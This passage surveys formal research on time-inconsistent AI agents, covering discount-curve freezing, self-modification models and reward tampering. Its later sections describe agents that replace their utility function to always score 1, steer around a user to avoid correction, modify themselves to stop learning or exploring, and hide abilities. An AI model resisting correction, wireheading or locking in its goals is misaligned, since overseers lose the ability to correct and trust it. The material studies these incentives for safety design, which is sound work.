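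The proof bounds each self's regret using the next self's. The first self's regret is the gap, by its own weights, between its best plan and what will really happen. The second self may estimate that gap differently, but because rewards can differ by at most 1, the two estimates differ by at most D(1,2). By the second self's weights, the first self's plan cannot beat the second self's own best plan, so the first self's regret is at most D(1,2) plus the second self's regret. Likewise, the second self's regret is at most D(2,3) plus the third's, and the chain can stop at date t because the first self has at most ε at stake after that.

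Applying the bound sensibly requires first putting the columns on a common scale, because multiplying a column by a constant changes the distances between columns but none of the agent's choices. For example, if every column of a sliding exponential matrix begins with 1, neighbouring columns are exactly 1 apart, even though the agent is perfectly consistent.

In the example of 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, halving Tuesday's column gives Tuesday a weight of 1/2 and Wednesday a weight of 1/4. Monday's column has 1/2 and 1/3, so the distance is 1/12. The largest reward is 30 instead of 1, so the bound on regret is 30/12 = 2.5, and the actual regret is 2. Tuesday's self would refuse any Wednesday reward below 32. If that reward were just under 32, the regret and the bound would both be just under 2.67.

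Lattimore and Hutter prove that the bound is nearly tight over longer periods too. In their construction, each self gives no weight to the current step and full weight to the following ones, up to a final date t. The agent moves along a corridor with no reward and can leave it for a side path with a reward of almost 1 per step. Each later side path has a very slightly higher reward. Since the current step does not count, every self prefers to go on to the next side path, and the agent reaches the end with nothing that the first self values. The first self's regret is (t−2)(1−α) and the bound is t−2+2α, where the small number α sets how much the side paths improve. With t = 102 and α = 0.001, the regret is 99.9 and the bound is 100.002. No bound that uses only the distances between neighbouring columns could be much lower in general, though this is little evidence of how much agents lose in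 less contrived settings.

The theorem shows that rounding errors are harmless. Suppose a computer is meant to use the same dated weights at every age, but stores each with an error of up to one billionth, in a task that ends after 1,000 steps. Two stored values of the same weight can then differ by two billionths. Over all dates and all pairs of neighbouring columns, these differences add up to about 0.001, while the rewards could add up to as much as 1,000.

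Limiting a planner's horizon is also safe if the weights are already small at the cutoff. If an exponential agent with γ = 0.9 ignores everything more than N steps ahead, its regret comes from the weights just beyond the cutoff. For N = 50, these add up to about 0.05, out of a possible total value of 10, and for N = 100 they add up to less than 0.0003. The two-step corridor agent isn't protected in this way, because its weights drop straight from 1 to 0.

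Regret is also the most the first self can gain by binding or rewriting its successors if it expects them to act naively, because regret is the difference in value between its best plan and what they would otherwise do. An agent whose weights are nearly consistent therefore has little to gain. Even a modest loss from rewriting would outweigh that gain, and the agent would then fail the fourth premise of the argument for self-modification. The theorem gives no similar limit for an agent whose later selves are sophisticated.

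### A game between selves

Strotz called the sophisticated agent's strategy consistent planning, in which a person picks the best plan among those he will actually follow. He compared such a person to a family of brothers living off an estate. Each year the eldest decides how to divide the income, then dies, and the next brother takes over. While in charge, a brother can tie up the estate in a trust or be especially generous to his favourites.

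Lattimore and Hutter treat this as a game in which each step has its own player, who chooses only the action at that step and judges the outcome by that step's column. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every possible history, no player could do better by changing its own action while the others keep to the policy. When the game has a last step, one can find an equilibrium by working out what the last player will do, then the player before, and so on back to the start. This method is called backward induction.

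In their example, the first self has weights d¹ = [2, 1, 2], and the second has d² = [*, 3, 1], where the star marks a date that has passed. The first self can move down and get 4 immediately and nothing later, or move right and get 1. If it moves right, the second self chooses between getting 3 immediately and getting 1 followed by 3.

| Course of action | Rewards | Worth to first self | Worth to second self |
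|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Right, then down | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Right, then right | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first self prefers the last course. But the second self will go down, because by its weights going down is worth 3 × 3 = 9 and going right is worth 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. (Both versions misprint this comparison by using the first self's weights on one side, which would make it 9 against 9.) A naive first self moves right expecting 9 and gets 5, while a sophisticated one foresees this and moves down for 8.

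A commitment that made the second self go right would raise a sophisticated agent's value from 8 to 9, a gain of 1. Because the first self weights immediate reward at 2, the agent would give up at most 0.5 units of immediate reward for the commitment. A naive agent's value would rise from 5 to 9, a gain of 4, but it already expects 9 and so would give up nothing.

Tuesday's self only loses by being bound, but the second self here can gain from it. The second self gets 6 if the first self can bind it, and nothing if the first self is sophisticated and has no means of commitment. Both selves are better off with the commitment, even though the second self would break it if it could once the first had moved right.

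Lattimore and Hutter use a variation on this example to prove that a consistent agent with different weights cannot always reproduce a sophisticated agent's choices. They cut the second self's reward for going down from 3 to 1. The second self now prefers to go right, so the first self goes right too. The first self originally took 4 at once over the sequence 1, 1, 3, but now it chooses the sequence, although neither option has changed. No single list of weights would lead a consistent agent to make both choices. Lowering the reward that tempts the second self has the same effect as a commitment, and the first self gains 1 from it.

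### Two equilibria and no rule for choosing between them

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists for every discount matrix and environment that meets their assumptions, even if the game never ends. There can be more than one equilibrium, and the corridor with a two-step horizon has exactly two. A self moves right if the next self will go up, because the next reward is larger. If the next self will move right, any later reward is outside the current self's horizon, so the current self goes up. The selves must therefore alternate. In one equilibrium the odd-numbered selves would go up, and the agent collects 1/2 at step 1. In the other the even-numbered selves would go up, and the agent collects 2/3 at step 2. Both outcomes are far better than that of naive selves, who collect nothing.

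The existence proof starts from games in which all rewards stop after some step T. Backward induction solves each of these games, and as T grows, one can always select a sequence of solutions that converges to a policy for the endless game. The corridor shows why the selection is necessary. The self at T goes up, the one at T−1 waits for it, the one at T−2 goes up, and so on. The first self therefore goes up if T is odd and waits if T is even, however large T is. The solutions for odd T converge to one equilibrium and those for even T to the other.

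Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self, since it moves first, can choose between the two equilibria and should choose the one that yields 2/3. But at step 2, the second self is the first of those that remain. If it may choose in the same way, it will prefer the equilibrium in which the next self goes up for 3/4, and the agent will again postpone forever. So foresight alone does not determine what this agent will do. Its selves also need some reason to expect one equilibrium rather than the other. Lattimore and Hutter list the choice of equilibrium as an open question.

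An agent might also try to reach an equilibrium by learning from its own record. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, study a naive agent that must decide when to stop, such as a gambler in a casino. After each round the agent sees what its later selves did, and it plans the next round assuming they will do the same again. With T periods, it becomes fully sophisticated after at most T−1 rounds, because each round corrects its forecast for at least one more period, working back from the last. Hu and Zhou measure how inconsistent the agent is by the number of rounds it needs.

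Their result depends on there being a last period. In the endless corridor, the same procedure alternates forever between two answers. The naive selves all move right. In the next round, every self expects this and goes up at once. In the round after that, every self expects its successor to go up, so it moves right to let the successor collect more.

Even when an equilibrium exists and is unique, finding it may take too long. Lattimore and Hutter's proof gives no procedure for computing an equilibrium in the endless game. Gan and colleagues give one for agents whose exponential discount factor changes over time and approaches a limit. Under a mild condition on the limit, all selves after some date T can use the same policy, and backward induction gives the choices of earlier selves. But T can be enormous. Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given first action belongs to some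 equilibrium is EXPTIME-hard, meaning that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the problem's description. This holds even if the discount factor changes only once, from a constant to zero. If the factor never changes, finding the best policy takes only polynomial time.

The first premise of the argument for self-modification, that the agent foresees its later choices, can fail for an agent that knows all its future weights but cannot compute what follows from them. The hard cases involve very distant dates, though, and Gan and colleagues also give a method for finding approximate equilibria, in which no self could gain more than a small amount by deviating. An approximate equilibrium would often give an agent enough foresight to see that it has a problem. Researchers are still extending these methods, and *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) covers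 sources of inconsistency other than discounting, such as preferences that penalise the variance of an outcome.

### Commitment without self-modification

Lattimore and Hutter mention commitment only briefly. In 2011 they wrote that an agent which knows it will become short-sighted may benefit from binding itself, even if it has to give something up to do so. The later version adds the example of a recovering alcoholic who pours away the drink in the morning because he knows he will be tempted that evening. The model can represent this because pouring away the drink is an ordinary action that changes which rewards will be available. If the first self in the three-step example could give up 0.4 of its immediate reward to remove the second self's temptation, it would get 9 − 0.8 = 8.2 instead of 8, and the equilibrium would include this sacrifice.

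The model cannot represent a rewrite, because the discount matrix is fixed before the agent takes its first step and no action can alter a column. By Theorem 13, an agent that could replace its later columns with rescalings of its present one would remove all conflict with its later selves, which amounts to keeping its present discount curve. But Lattimore and Hutter prove nothing about whether an agent would do this, what it would give up to do so, or whether its successors would keep the new columns. They advise whoever chooses the matrix to use consistent weights from the start, because the selves of an inconsistent agent may have several equilibria and no agreed way to choose among them.

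## Which preferences the agent would lock in

An agent that rewrites itself judges the change by its present weights, so by Theorem 13, the best successor it can make is one that gives the remaining dates those same weights, up to a constant multiple.

Suppose an agent with sliding weights d(t) makes the change at step 0. When its successor is at step m, a reward t steps ahead is t + m steps from the change, so the successor should give it the weight d(t+m). For the agent with weights 1/(1+t), this is 1/(1+t+m), the formula that Miller and Yampolskiy propose. Each reward's weight now depends on how long after the change it arrives, and no longer shifts as the agent moves forward in time.

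abramdemski (2012), in *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, had already described the result in words. A hyperbolic agent that could modify itself perfectly would fix its hyperbola to one point in time, and its discounting would then flatten out over the rest of its life. Lattimore and Hutter supply the general recipe, since any first column that an agent keeps for life is consistent. None of these works carries the calculation further. The growth rates, the β–δ and constant-horizon cases and the effect of the date of change follow from them by simple arithmetic, but they are derivations, not published findings.

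### Why it would not usually become exponential

An agent that can rewrite itself can remove its inconsistency without becoming an exponential discounter, by tying its weights to calendar dates so that they stop sliding forward as time passes. Callender points out in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (2021) that many writers report Strotz's theorem as proving that a plan is consistent if and only if the discounting is exponential, but the theorem applies only to sliding weights.

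Part of the confusion is over the word "exponential". Rasmusen uses it for any weights attached to dates, even if the rate changes from year to year. The frozen agent is exponential in that sense, but not in the usual sense, where each step multiplies the weight by the same factor.

A frozen agent and an exponential successor can choose differently. Suppose that on Monday an agent with weights 1/(1+t) expects two choices: 7 on Tuesday or 10 on Wednesday, and then 7 on Wednesday or 10 on Thursday. By Monday's weights, the options in the first choice are worth 3.50 and 3.33, so the agent wants to take the 7. The options in the second are worth 2.33 and 2.50, so it wants to wait for the 10. The frozen agent follows both preferences. An exponential successor has to treat the two choices alike, because each is between 7 and 10 a day later. It waits both times if its daily discount factor δ is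 above 0.7 and takes the 7 both times if δ is below that. Either way, one of its choices is worth 1/6 less than the alternative by Monday's weights.

In Strotz's continuous-time model, the person who ends up discounting exponentially is the one who cannot bind himself. He replaces his true discount curve with the exponential curve that has the same slope at the present moment. If his true curve is 1/(1+t), with t in days, the replacement multiplies a reward's value by about 0.37 for each day of delay. A reward nine days away then counts for roughly one eight-thousandth of its value, compared with a tenth on the true curve. A person who can commit does not need this substitute. He holds his later selves to today's weights, which Strotz says he will always prefer to do if he is certain about the future. An agent that can modify itself is in the same position as the person who can commit.

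abramdemski also considers an agent that makes peace with its later selves by accepting their steep discounting as its own. Almost any constant rate could then become a stable habit, and circumstances would decide which. The post offers this as a guess about people, starting from the observation that hyperbolic discounting seems to fade with age, but in the comments abramdemski doubted the evidence that adults discount consistently. The remark about freezing the hyperbola needs no such evidence.

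Callender constructs a better argument for exponential discounting, though he ends up rejecting it. Many philosophers hold that position in time alone is no reason to care more or less about something. If so, no calendar date should have special status, and preferences should be time-invariant. By Halevy's result, preferences that are both time-invariant and time-consistent are stationary, which (with some standard assumptions) makes the discounting exponential. The frozen agent's preferences are not time-invariant, because it gives permanent importance to whatever day it happened to gain the ability to change itself. An agent that cared enough about not being arbitrary might therefore accept the loss of 1/6 and become exponential. But it would have to care about that already, and a discount function alone does not include such a concern.

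### What the frozen curves look like

One measure of patience is the one-step factor, the weight an agent gives to the next step divided by the weight it gives to the current one. For the frozen hyperbola, this factor is (1+m)/(2+m), where m is the number of steps since the change. It rises from 1/2 at the time of the change to 2/3 one step later and 10/11 after nine steps. An agent that never changed itself would have a factor of 1/2 at every step.

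At m steps after the change, dividing the frozen weights by the weight on the current step gives 1/(1 + t/(1+m)) for a reward t steps away. This is also a hyperbola, but a shallower one. At step 9 it is 1/(1+0.1t), which happens to be the curve Rasmusen uses to show that weights can be hyperbolic in shape and still consistent. In his table, the curve's discount rate falls from 10% in the first period to 7% in the sixth. A reward loses half its value at a delay of 1+m steps. If each step is a day, that delay is one day at the time of the change, ten days at step 9 and just over a year when the change is a year old.

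Hutter found a similar growth in foresight for weights that fall as a power of the agent's age. He saw it as an advantage that a designer need not choose a time scale for such an agent in advance. The self-modifying agent grows more patient because it keeps the preferences it had on one day, which already gave day 100 and day 101 nearly the same weight, and not because it chose patience for its own sake.

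A β–δ agent that freezes its current discount curve becomes an exponential discounter, but only from the step after the change. Its weights at the time of the change are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. From the next step on, every remaining weight contains the same β, which cancels, so the successor discounts exponentially at δ. With Rasmusen's illustrative values of β = 0.8 and δ = 0.96 and steps of a year, the agent would discount the coming year by about 23% and every later year by 4%. In economic models where an agent chooses its successor's present bias, this corresponds to choosing a β of 1.

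The agent keeps its bias toward the moment at which it makes the change, so it spends freely today and binds itself to be patient from tomorrow. Strotz noticed that people, too, commonly schedule austerity to begin later. His example is the United States Army, which customarily gave volunteers a furlough starting on the day they enlisted. He thought this attracted men who wanted the army's paternalism, but only later.

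A constant-horizon agent that freezes its curve cares equally about the first H dates, starting with the date of the change, and not at all about later ones. Lattimore and Hutter call this a fixed lifetime, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also allows for a finite-horizon agent that does not care what happens after a set time step. If the naive corridor agent with a two-step horizon could freeze its weights at step 1, it would wait once, go up at step 2 and collect 2/3 instead of nothing.

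| Steps since the change | 1/(1+t), left sliding | 1/(1+t), frozen | β–δ (0.8, 0.96), frozen | Horizon of 5 steps, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.96 | no weight on any date |

Once the horizon has passed, every policy is equally good for the frozen agent, so its behavior can no longer be predicted from its preferences. Lattimore and Hutter's theorems do not apply here because they assume that each self cares about at least one remaining date. The agent would have no reason to protect itself or resist further change, but also no reason to avoid doing damage.

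The agent might not end up indifferent, however. The self that makes the change doesn't care what happens after its horizon, so it would be just as content to keep the old sliding weights from then on. Its choice between the two would depend on something other than its discounting, such as which edit was easier to make.

### How the date of the change matters

Whether an agent takes 16 on Tuesday or waits for 30 on Wednesday can depend on when it becomes able to rewrite itself. Suppose it weights a reward t days away by 1/(1+t). If it gains the ability on Monday, it locks in weights of 1/2 for Tuesday and 1/3 for Wednesday, so it waits for the 30. If it gains the ability on Tuesday, it locks in weights of 1 for Tuesday and 1/2 for Wednesday, so it takes the 16. The agent starts with the same discount function in both cases and is time-consistent after the rewrite.

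| Discounting before the change | Ability gained on Monday (16 / 30) | Ability gained on Tuesday (16 / 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic 1/(1+t) | 8 / 10, waits | 16 / 15, takes 16 |
| β–δ with β = 0.5, δ = 1 | 8 / 15, waits | 16 / 15, takes 16 |
| Constant horizon of two steps | 16 / 0, takes 16 | 16 / 30, waits |
| Exponential, δ = 0.6 | 9.6 / 10.8, waits | 16 / 18, waits |

The constant-horizon agent would instead lock in impatience. On Monday, Wednesday is beyond its horizon, so Monday's self wants the 16 and would bind Tuesday's self to take it. Gaining the ability early therefore does not always lock in patience. The date makes no difference for the exponential agent, because it ranks everything the same way under its frozen curve as under its sliding curve.

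Predicting which preferences the agent would lock in therefore requires knowing both its discount function and when it will become consistent. That date may depend on a hardware upgrade, on when supervisors grant access to the agent's code, or on how long the agent hides its abilities.

The date on which the hyperbolic agent freezes its curve matters most for choices soon afterward. A week after that Tuesday, an agent that froze its curve on Monday has a one-step factor of 9/10, and one that froze it on Tuesday has a factor of 8/9. They disagree only when the earlier reward is between 88.9% and 90% of the later one. If the two dates are further apart, the difference lasts longer. If one agent froze its curve on day 0 and the other on day 100, their one-step factors on day 100 are 101/102 and 1/2.

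Monday's self would still rather have Tuesday's self make the change than have nobody make it. Suppose the agent then faces a second choice, between 16 on Wednesday and 30 on Thursday. Monday's self values these at 5.33 and 7.50, so it wants to wait. An agent that never rewrites itself will take the 16 on Wednesday. One that froze its discount curve on Tuesday will wait, because it still values the two at 8 and 10. Changing on Tuesday therefore gets Monday's self the outcome it prefers in the second choice, though not in the first.

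Strotz raised the same problem about the irrevocable trust. He asked which date's wishes should count if the person who made the trust later tries to revoke it. He suggested trusting people to divide their resources among future dates as long as none of those dates is close, for example by making a plan that starts a couple of years from now. For a hyperbolic agent, this rule would remove most of the dependence on the date of change, since the discount curve is already nearly flat two years out. The agent's designers might want such a rule, but the agent would not adopt it willingly, because it leaves out the near dates that the agent weights most heavily.

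An observer could sometimes infer from an agent's behaviour when it locked in its preferences. If the original curve was 1/(1+t), a one-step discount factor of 10/11 means the change happened nine steps ago. But an agent that never changed itself and has sliding weights 1/(1+0.1t) makes the same choices that day. The observer has to measure again to tell them apart. Ten steps later, the frozen agent's factor has risen to 20/21, while the other's is still 10/11.

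### Why a copy does not preserve the agent's preferences

In the formula 1/(1+t), t is counted from whenever the agent applies the formula. A successor that inherited only the formula would count from a later date and so give the same dates different weights. To preserve its preferences, Monday's agent would have to hand over either the weight for each date or the formula with Monday fixed as the starting point.

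Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity* (2017), calls preferences that refer to the present in this way "centred". Halevy's time-invariance seems to require only that an agent's centred preferences stay fixed. A hyperbolic agent that meets this condition keeps changing its mind about particular dates. When people say that an AI would preserve its goals, they could mean that it keeps its centred preferences or that it keeps its ranking of dated outcomes, and only an exponential agent can keep both.

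A test at the time of copying would not reveal the problem, because on Monday the copy and the original give identical answers to every question, including questions about Tuesday. If both keep running, they will also agree on Tuesday, when both want the 16. The disagreement is between Monday's agent and any agent that acts later, so a test has to compare the successor's choices with rankings the agent recorded beforehand.

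*Where do selfish values come from?* discusses a similar difficulty with the word "me". The post argues that some kinds of selfish agent are not reflectively consistent, meaning that they would not approve of their own way of deciding and might modify themselves. It suggests that people may have begun as such agents and changed into ones whose values rest on a detailed description of themselves. Such a description fixes what "me" refers to, as a calendar date fixes what "now" refers to. The post also warns that people do not judge themselves by their own decision theory as an AI might, so the human case is weak evidence about machines.

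Dated weights are not always enough to preserve what an agent wants. Schwarz imagines a person who enjoys wine now and then but not every day. This person wants wine today but not in ten days, because he will have had some the day before that. His preferences are consistent, since in ten days he will still agree. But no list of weights on separate days can express them, because the value of wine on one day depends on the days around it. An agent like this would have to pass on its ranking of whole histories, including the part that has already happened. The formula d(t+m) works only if the total value is the sum of the rewards on different dates.

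### The clock the agent needs

An agent with a frozen hyperbolic discount curve must know how long ago it made the change. Miller and Yampolskiy define m as the number of periods since the modification, but in discussing relativity they count from the AI's creation. The two counts differ unless the AI modifies itself as soon as it exists. Suppose an agent gains the ability to modify itself nine days after its creation and must choose between a payoff of 16 now and 30 tomorrow. By its present weights, it prefers the 16. If it counted from its creation, its discount factor between today and tomorrow would become 10/11, and it would wait for the 30. An agent judging by its present weights would not choose that change, so the count has to start at the modification.

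Because of relativity, two copies of an agent can disagree about m, the number of steps since the agent froze its discount curve. Suppose each step is a year, and after the freeze one copy leaves on a fast ship, returning after ten years at home but only two on board. The copy that stayed now has a one-step discount factor of 11/12, while the traveller has 3/4. If each is offered 9 now or 11 in a year, the copy that stayed waits and the traveller takes the 9. Two exponential copies would agree once reunited, because their one-step factor doesn't depend on elapsed time. A frozen β–δ agent also stops needing the clock after its first step, because its one-step factor is constant from then on.

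A partly bound self might deliberately change its own reading of elapsed time. An agent that has completely rewritten itself has no motive to do so, because a false reading would give its successors different weights from its own, and it would expect to be worse off as a result.

Ordinary faults are more likely to cause trouble for a computer on Earth. If the agent stores m as a counter and someone restores the agent from a backup made on the day of the change, the counter returns to zero and the agent is as impatient as it was that day. Regular resets would bring back the inconsistency that the rewrite removed. Small errors do less harm, and their effect shrinks over time. A count that is one step too high raises the one-step factor by 1/6 on the day of the change but by only 1/132 at step 9. Storing the date of the change and reading an outside clock would avoid the reset problem, but the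 agent would then depend on whoever controls that clock.

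## Formal models of agents that can change their own goals

Whether an agent would freeze its discount curve depends on how it scores freezing against its other options. In the 2016 model of Everitt and colleagues, each action combines an ordinary move in the world with a choice of the agent's next policy, in one version, or its next utility function, in the other. To stay as it is, the agent chooses the one it already has.

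In the policy version, the next self follows the policy it receives. In the utility version, the next self receives a function that scores each history between 0 and 1, and works out which action is best by that function. The two versions allow much the same behaviour, because every policy is optimal for some utility function. One such function assigns 1 whenever the latest action agrees with the policy, and 0 otherwise.

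The model overstates what real systems can do, since the agent can make any change at any step without penalty. This assumption is suitable for the main theorem, that one kind of agent will not use the ability harmfully, because an agent with fewer opportunities to make changes would have even less chance to do damage.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that neither the utility functions nor the agent's beliefs about the environment depend on which modifications the agent has made. A modification therefore matters only through what the agent does afterwards. They could have added a penalty for self-modification, but it would be hard to write a utility function that allowed only useful changes, such as one that speeds up the agent's calculations.

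### Three ways to value a change

To evaluate a possible change, the agent needs a utility function to score the future and a forecast of who will choose the actions. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ in the utility function and forecast they use.

| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects later actions to come from | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have by then | its present policy | wants to |
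| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | indifferent |
| Realistic | its present utility function | whatever policy it will have by then | avoids harmful changes |

In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

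The hedonistic agent types the command. Theorem 14 states that always choosing this new function is optimal for such an agent. The proof is that a score of 1 at every step is worth 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1−γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9, and no future can be worth more. Afterwards the agent has no reason to play well, though it may have a reason to stop anyone from changing the function back.

The ignorant agent may or may not make the modification. By Theorem 15, two policies have the same ignorant value if they differ only in the modification they make at some step. The agent predicts the future as if its current policy will keep choosing its moves, so replacing that policy doesn't affect the value it calculates. It could therefore ruin its own play by accident, because it would see no reason to avoid doing so.

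The realistic agent does not type the command, because it foresees that a future self with a constant utility function would play chess badly, and it judges that play by its current utility function. Theorem 16 shows more generally that if the initial policy is optimal by the realistic measure, then at every later step the action the agent takes is worth as much, by the initial utility function, as the action the initial policy would have chosen.

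The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act badly after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation a positive probability, the bad response lowers the successor's expected value. Keeping the original policy is strictly better, so an optimal agent will keep it or choose something equally good. The same reasoning applies to the next step.

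The theorem allows harmless changes, as well as a successor with bad instructions for situations that will never arise while it behaves as planned. It also does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that the program reports wins that never happened, because that changes the utility function's input, not the function itself.

### What happens when the weights slide

All three agents discount by one constant γ, an assumption that an earlier proof also relies on. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) let his agents use almost any discount weights, but he switched to a constant γ for self-modification because his formula for the value of a policy required it. He proved that an agent which changes itself only for a strict gain will never change itself. If some other successor were strictly better, cancelling γ from both sides of the comparison would show that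 the next self had failed to make its own best choice, which contradicts its definition.

Hibbard concluded that the agent would change neither its utility function nor its discounting. But the cancellation in his argument works only if the present self and the next self rank the remaining futures the same way. When discount weights depend on the delay from each self's present, only exponential weights guarantee this.

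Neither Hibbard nor Everitt and colleagues work out what happens with other weights. The following unpublished calculation is derived from the 2016 definitions, with 1/(1+t) in place of γᵗ.

In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, an agent chooses between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. In the policy version of the model, Monday's agent can ensure that it waits for the 30. A policy covers every history, so the agent can keep a rule to wait on Tuesday, and Tuesday's self will follow it.

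In the utility version, Tuesday's self works out its own best action. If Monday's agent leaves the utility function alone, Tuesday's self compares 16 with 15 and takes the 16, which is worth 8 on Monday. If Monday's agent instead installs a function that multiplies Tuesday's payoff by three quarters and leaves Wednesday's at 15, Tuesday's self compares 12 with 15 and waits. Monday's agent uses its current function to value this outcome, at 30 × 1/3 = 10. A realistic agent with sliding hyperbolic weights therefore strictly prefers to modify itself, and would give up as much as 2 to do it. The new function gives Tuesday's self the same ratio between the options (12 to 15) as Monday's self has (8 to 10).

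The table compares this agent with three others. The last column shows the value of a destructive change, after which Tuesday's self would take neither payment.

| Planning | Discounting | Value of no change | Value of making Tuesday's self wait | Value of the destructive change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | exponential, δ = 0.6 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Realistic | exponential, δ = 0.6 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 0 |
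| Ignorant | hyperbolic, sliding | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | hyperbolic, sliding | 8 | 10 | 0 |

Only the realistic hyperbolic agent expects to gain by changing itself. The ignorant hyperbolic agent, like a naive one, expects to get the 30 whatever it does, so it sees no benefit in the change.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the 2016 result as saying that an agent will preserve its utility function if it evaluates future scenarios by its current function, it can predict how a modification would affect its future policy, and the function does not itself endorse modification. The realistic hyperbolic agent meets all three conditions and still changes itself. A fourth condition is needed, that the later self, if left alone, would rank the remaining futures as the present self does. Exponential discounting with a constant factor and a constant utility function guarantees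 this.

### Agents that ignore their own inconsistency

An agent's preferences can also shift because somebody edits them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent whose reward function may change while it is running. At each step, the agent scores possible futures with its current reward function. If a user then corrects the function, the agent changes its plans and may have to undo its own work. The main model adds up rewards over a finite number of steps without discounting, so the inconsistency comes entirely from the changing function.

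They distinguish two kinds of agent. One takes the inconsistency into account and, like a sophisticated hyperbolic agent, uses backward induction to predict what its later selves will do with the functions they will have. The other ignores the inconsistency and plans as if it will control every later action and its present function will never change. Its later selves actually follow whatever function they then have, so it resembles a naive agent.

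Their example is a small grid in which an agent can push one diamond and two rocks into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there, but they mistakenly set the initial reward function to give +1 at each step for every rock in the goal area and −1 for the diamond. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also reverse the sign of either number by standing on a particular square. The table includes two other designs for comparison.

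| Design | Behaviour | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will actually receive | sets both numbers to +1 | rocks and diamond |
| Uses its present function and takes inconsistency into account | avoids the user and leaves the numbers alone | rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores inconsistency | does not avoid the user and accepts the correction | diamond |
| Tries to learn the function the designers intended | goes to the user as soon as possible | diamond |

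The agent that takes inconsistency into account compares the outcomes in advance. By its present function, two rocks in the goal area are worth 2 per step and the diamond is worth −1 per step. If it meets the user, its later selves will bring the diamond instead of the rocks, so it goes around the user. The agent that ignores inconsistency doesn't make this comparison. It sets out to collect rocks, passes the user, and then collects the diamond with its corrected function.

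Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to show that these incentives are not limited to the grid. In the diagrams, arrows run from each choice to whatever it can affect. An agent can have a reason to influence its future reward function only if a chain of arrows leads from its present choice, through that function, to a reward it cares about now. Such a chain exists for the agent that takes inconsistency into account, because its choice affects the later function, which affects the later action, which affects the state of the world. The agent that ignores inconsistency has no such chain because it does not expect the later function to affect the later action.

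They need three assumptions to rule out other reasons for interfering with the function:

1. The reward function is private, so it affects the world only through what the agent does.
2. It is uninformative, so the agent cannot use it to learn how the world will develop.
3. It is state-based, so the reward depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent will have later.

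If all three assumptions hold, the agent that takes inconsistency into account can have reason to influence its future reward function only to preserve it. The agent that ignores inconsistency has no reason to influence the function at all, a result that follows from the first and third assumptions alone. Each assumption can fail in practice. For example, if others can see the function, the agent may gain by changing it to win their cooperation. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal information, the agent may make the change to learn from it.

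A causal diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. The claim about preservation is therefore that the agent may have this reason and can have no other. "Preserve" here means keeping later choices in line with present preferences, which requires a change if the agent has sliding weights.

An agent's incentive to rewrite itself thus depends on how it plans as well as on how it discounts. In the grid, two agents with the same reward function treat the user in opposite ways because one predicts its later choices and the other does not. In the 16-or-30 example, two agents with the same hyperbolic weights differ for the same reason. An agent's discount curve alone is therefore not enough to predict whether it would try to change itself. Because some common learning algorithms may ignore inconsistency by default,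 even a very capable system could have steeply sliding weights and no tendency to fix them.

Ignoring the future in this way looks like a defect in the 2016 paper, because it lets an agent damage itself by accident, and like a safety feature in the 2021 paper, because it also lets a user correct the agent. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

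### The agent that would stop learning what to value

The realistic agent's resistance to change is a problem for designers who want an agent to learn its goals gradually. In one approach, the agent starts with a rough utility function and replaces it with a better one as evidence about human wishes comes in. Everitt and colleagues noted in 2016 that a realistic agent of this kind would have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning. It judges the future by its current rough function, and by that standard a future self with an improved function would pursue the wrong goals.

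The learning agent may be time-inconsistent even if it discounts exponentially, because it can foresee that its preferences will change. Like the hyperbolic agent's, its remedy is to make its later selves serve its current preferences. This makes the hyperbolic agent's planning steadier, but it makes permanent any mistakes the learning agent has not yet corrected. Everitt and colleagues expect a similar problem with exploration. Trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run, so a realistic agent programmed to explore may modify itself to stop.

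The problem disappears if learning gives the agent information about a fixed goal instead of replacing the goal. The last agent in the grid example is built this way. From the start, it wants whatever the designers intended but is uncertain what that is. Visiting the user serves its present goal, so it goes there at once. Such an agent changes its plans when it learns something, but its earlier self would approve of the new plans. The 2021 paper warns that programmers can easily get this wrong. If the program scores every simulated future by its current best guess at the goal, it leaves out the learning that would happen along the way, and the agent ends up ignoring inconsistency.

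*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert a goal into one under which the agent accepts goal updates, provided that the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) test working systems that judge changes as the realistic agent does. They treat every new piece of experience as a possible modification of the agent. When the observed reward differs from what the agent expected, the program forecasts two short training runs, one with the new experience and one without it. It scores both resulting policies with the agent's current estimate of value, and accepts the experience only if including it does not lower the score.

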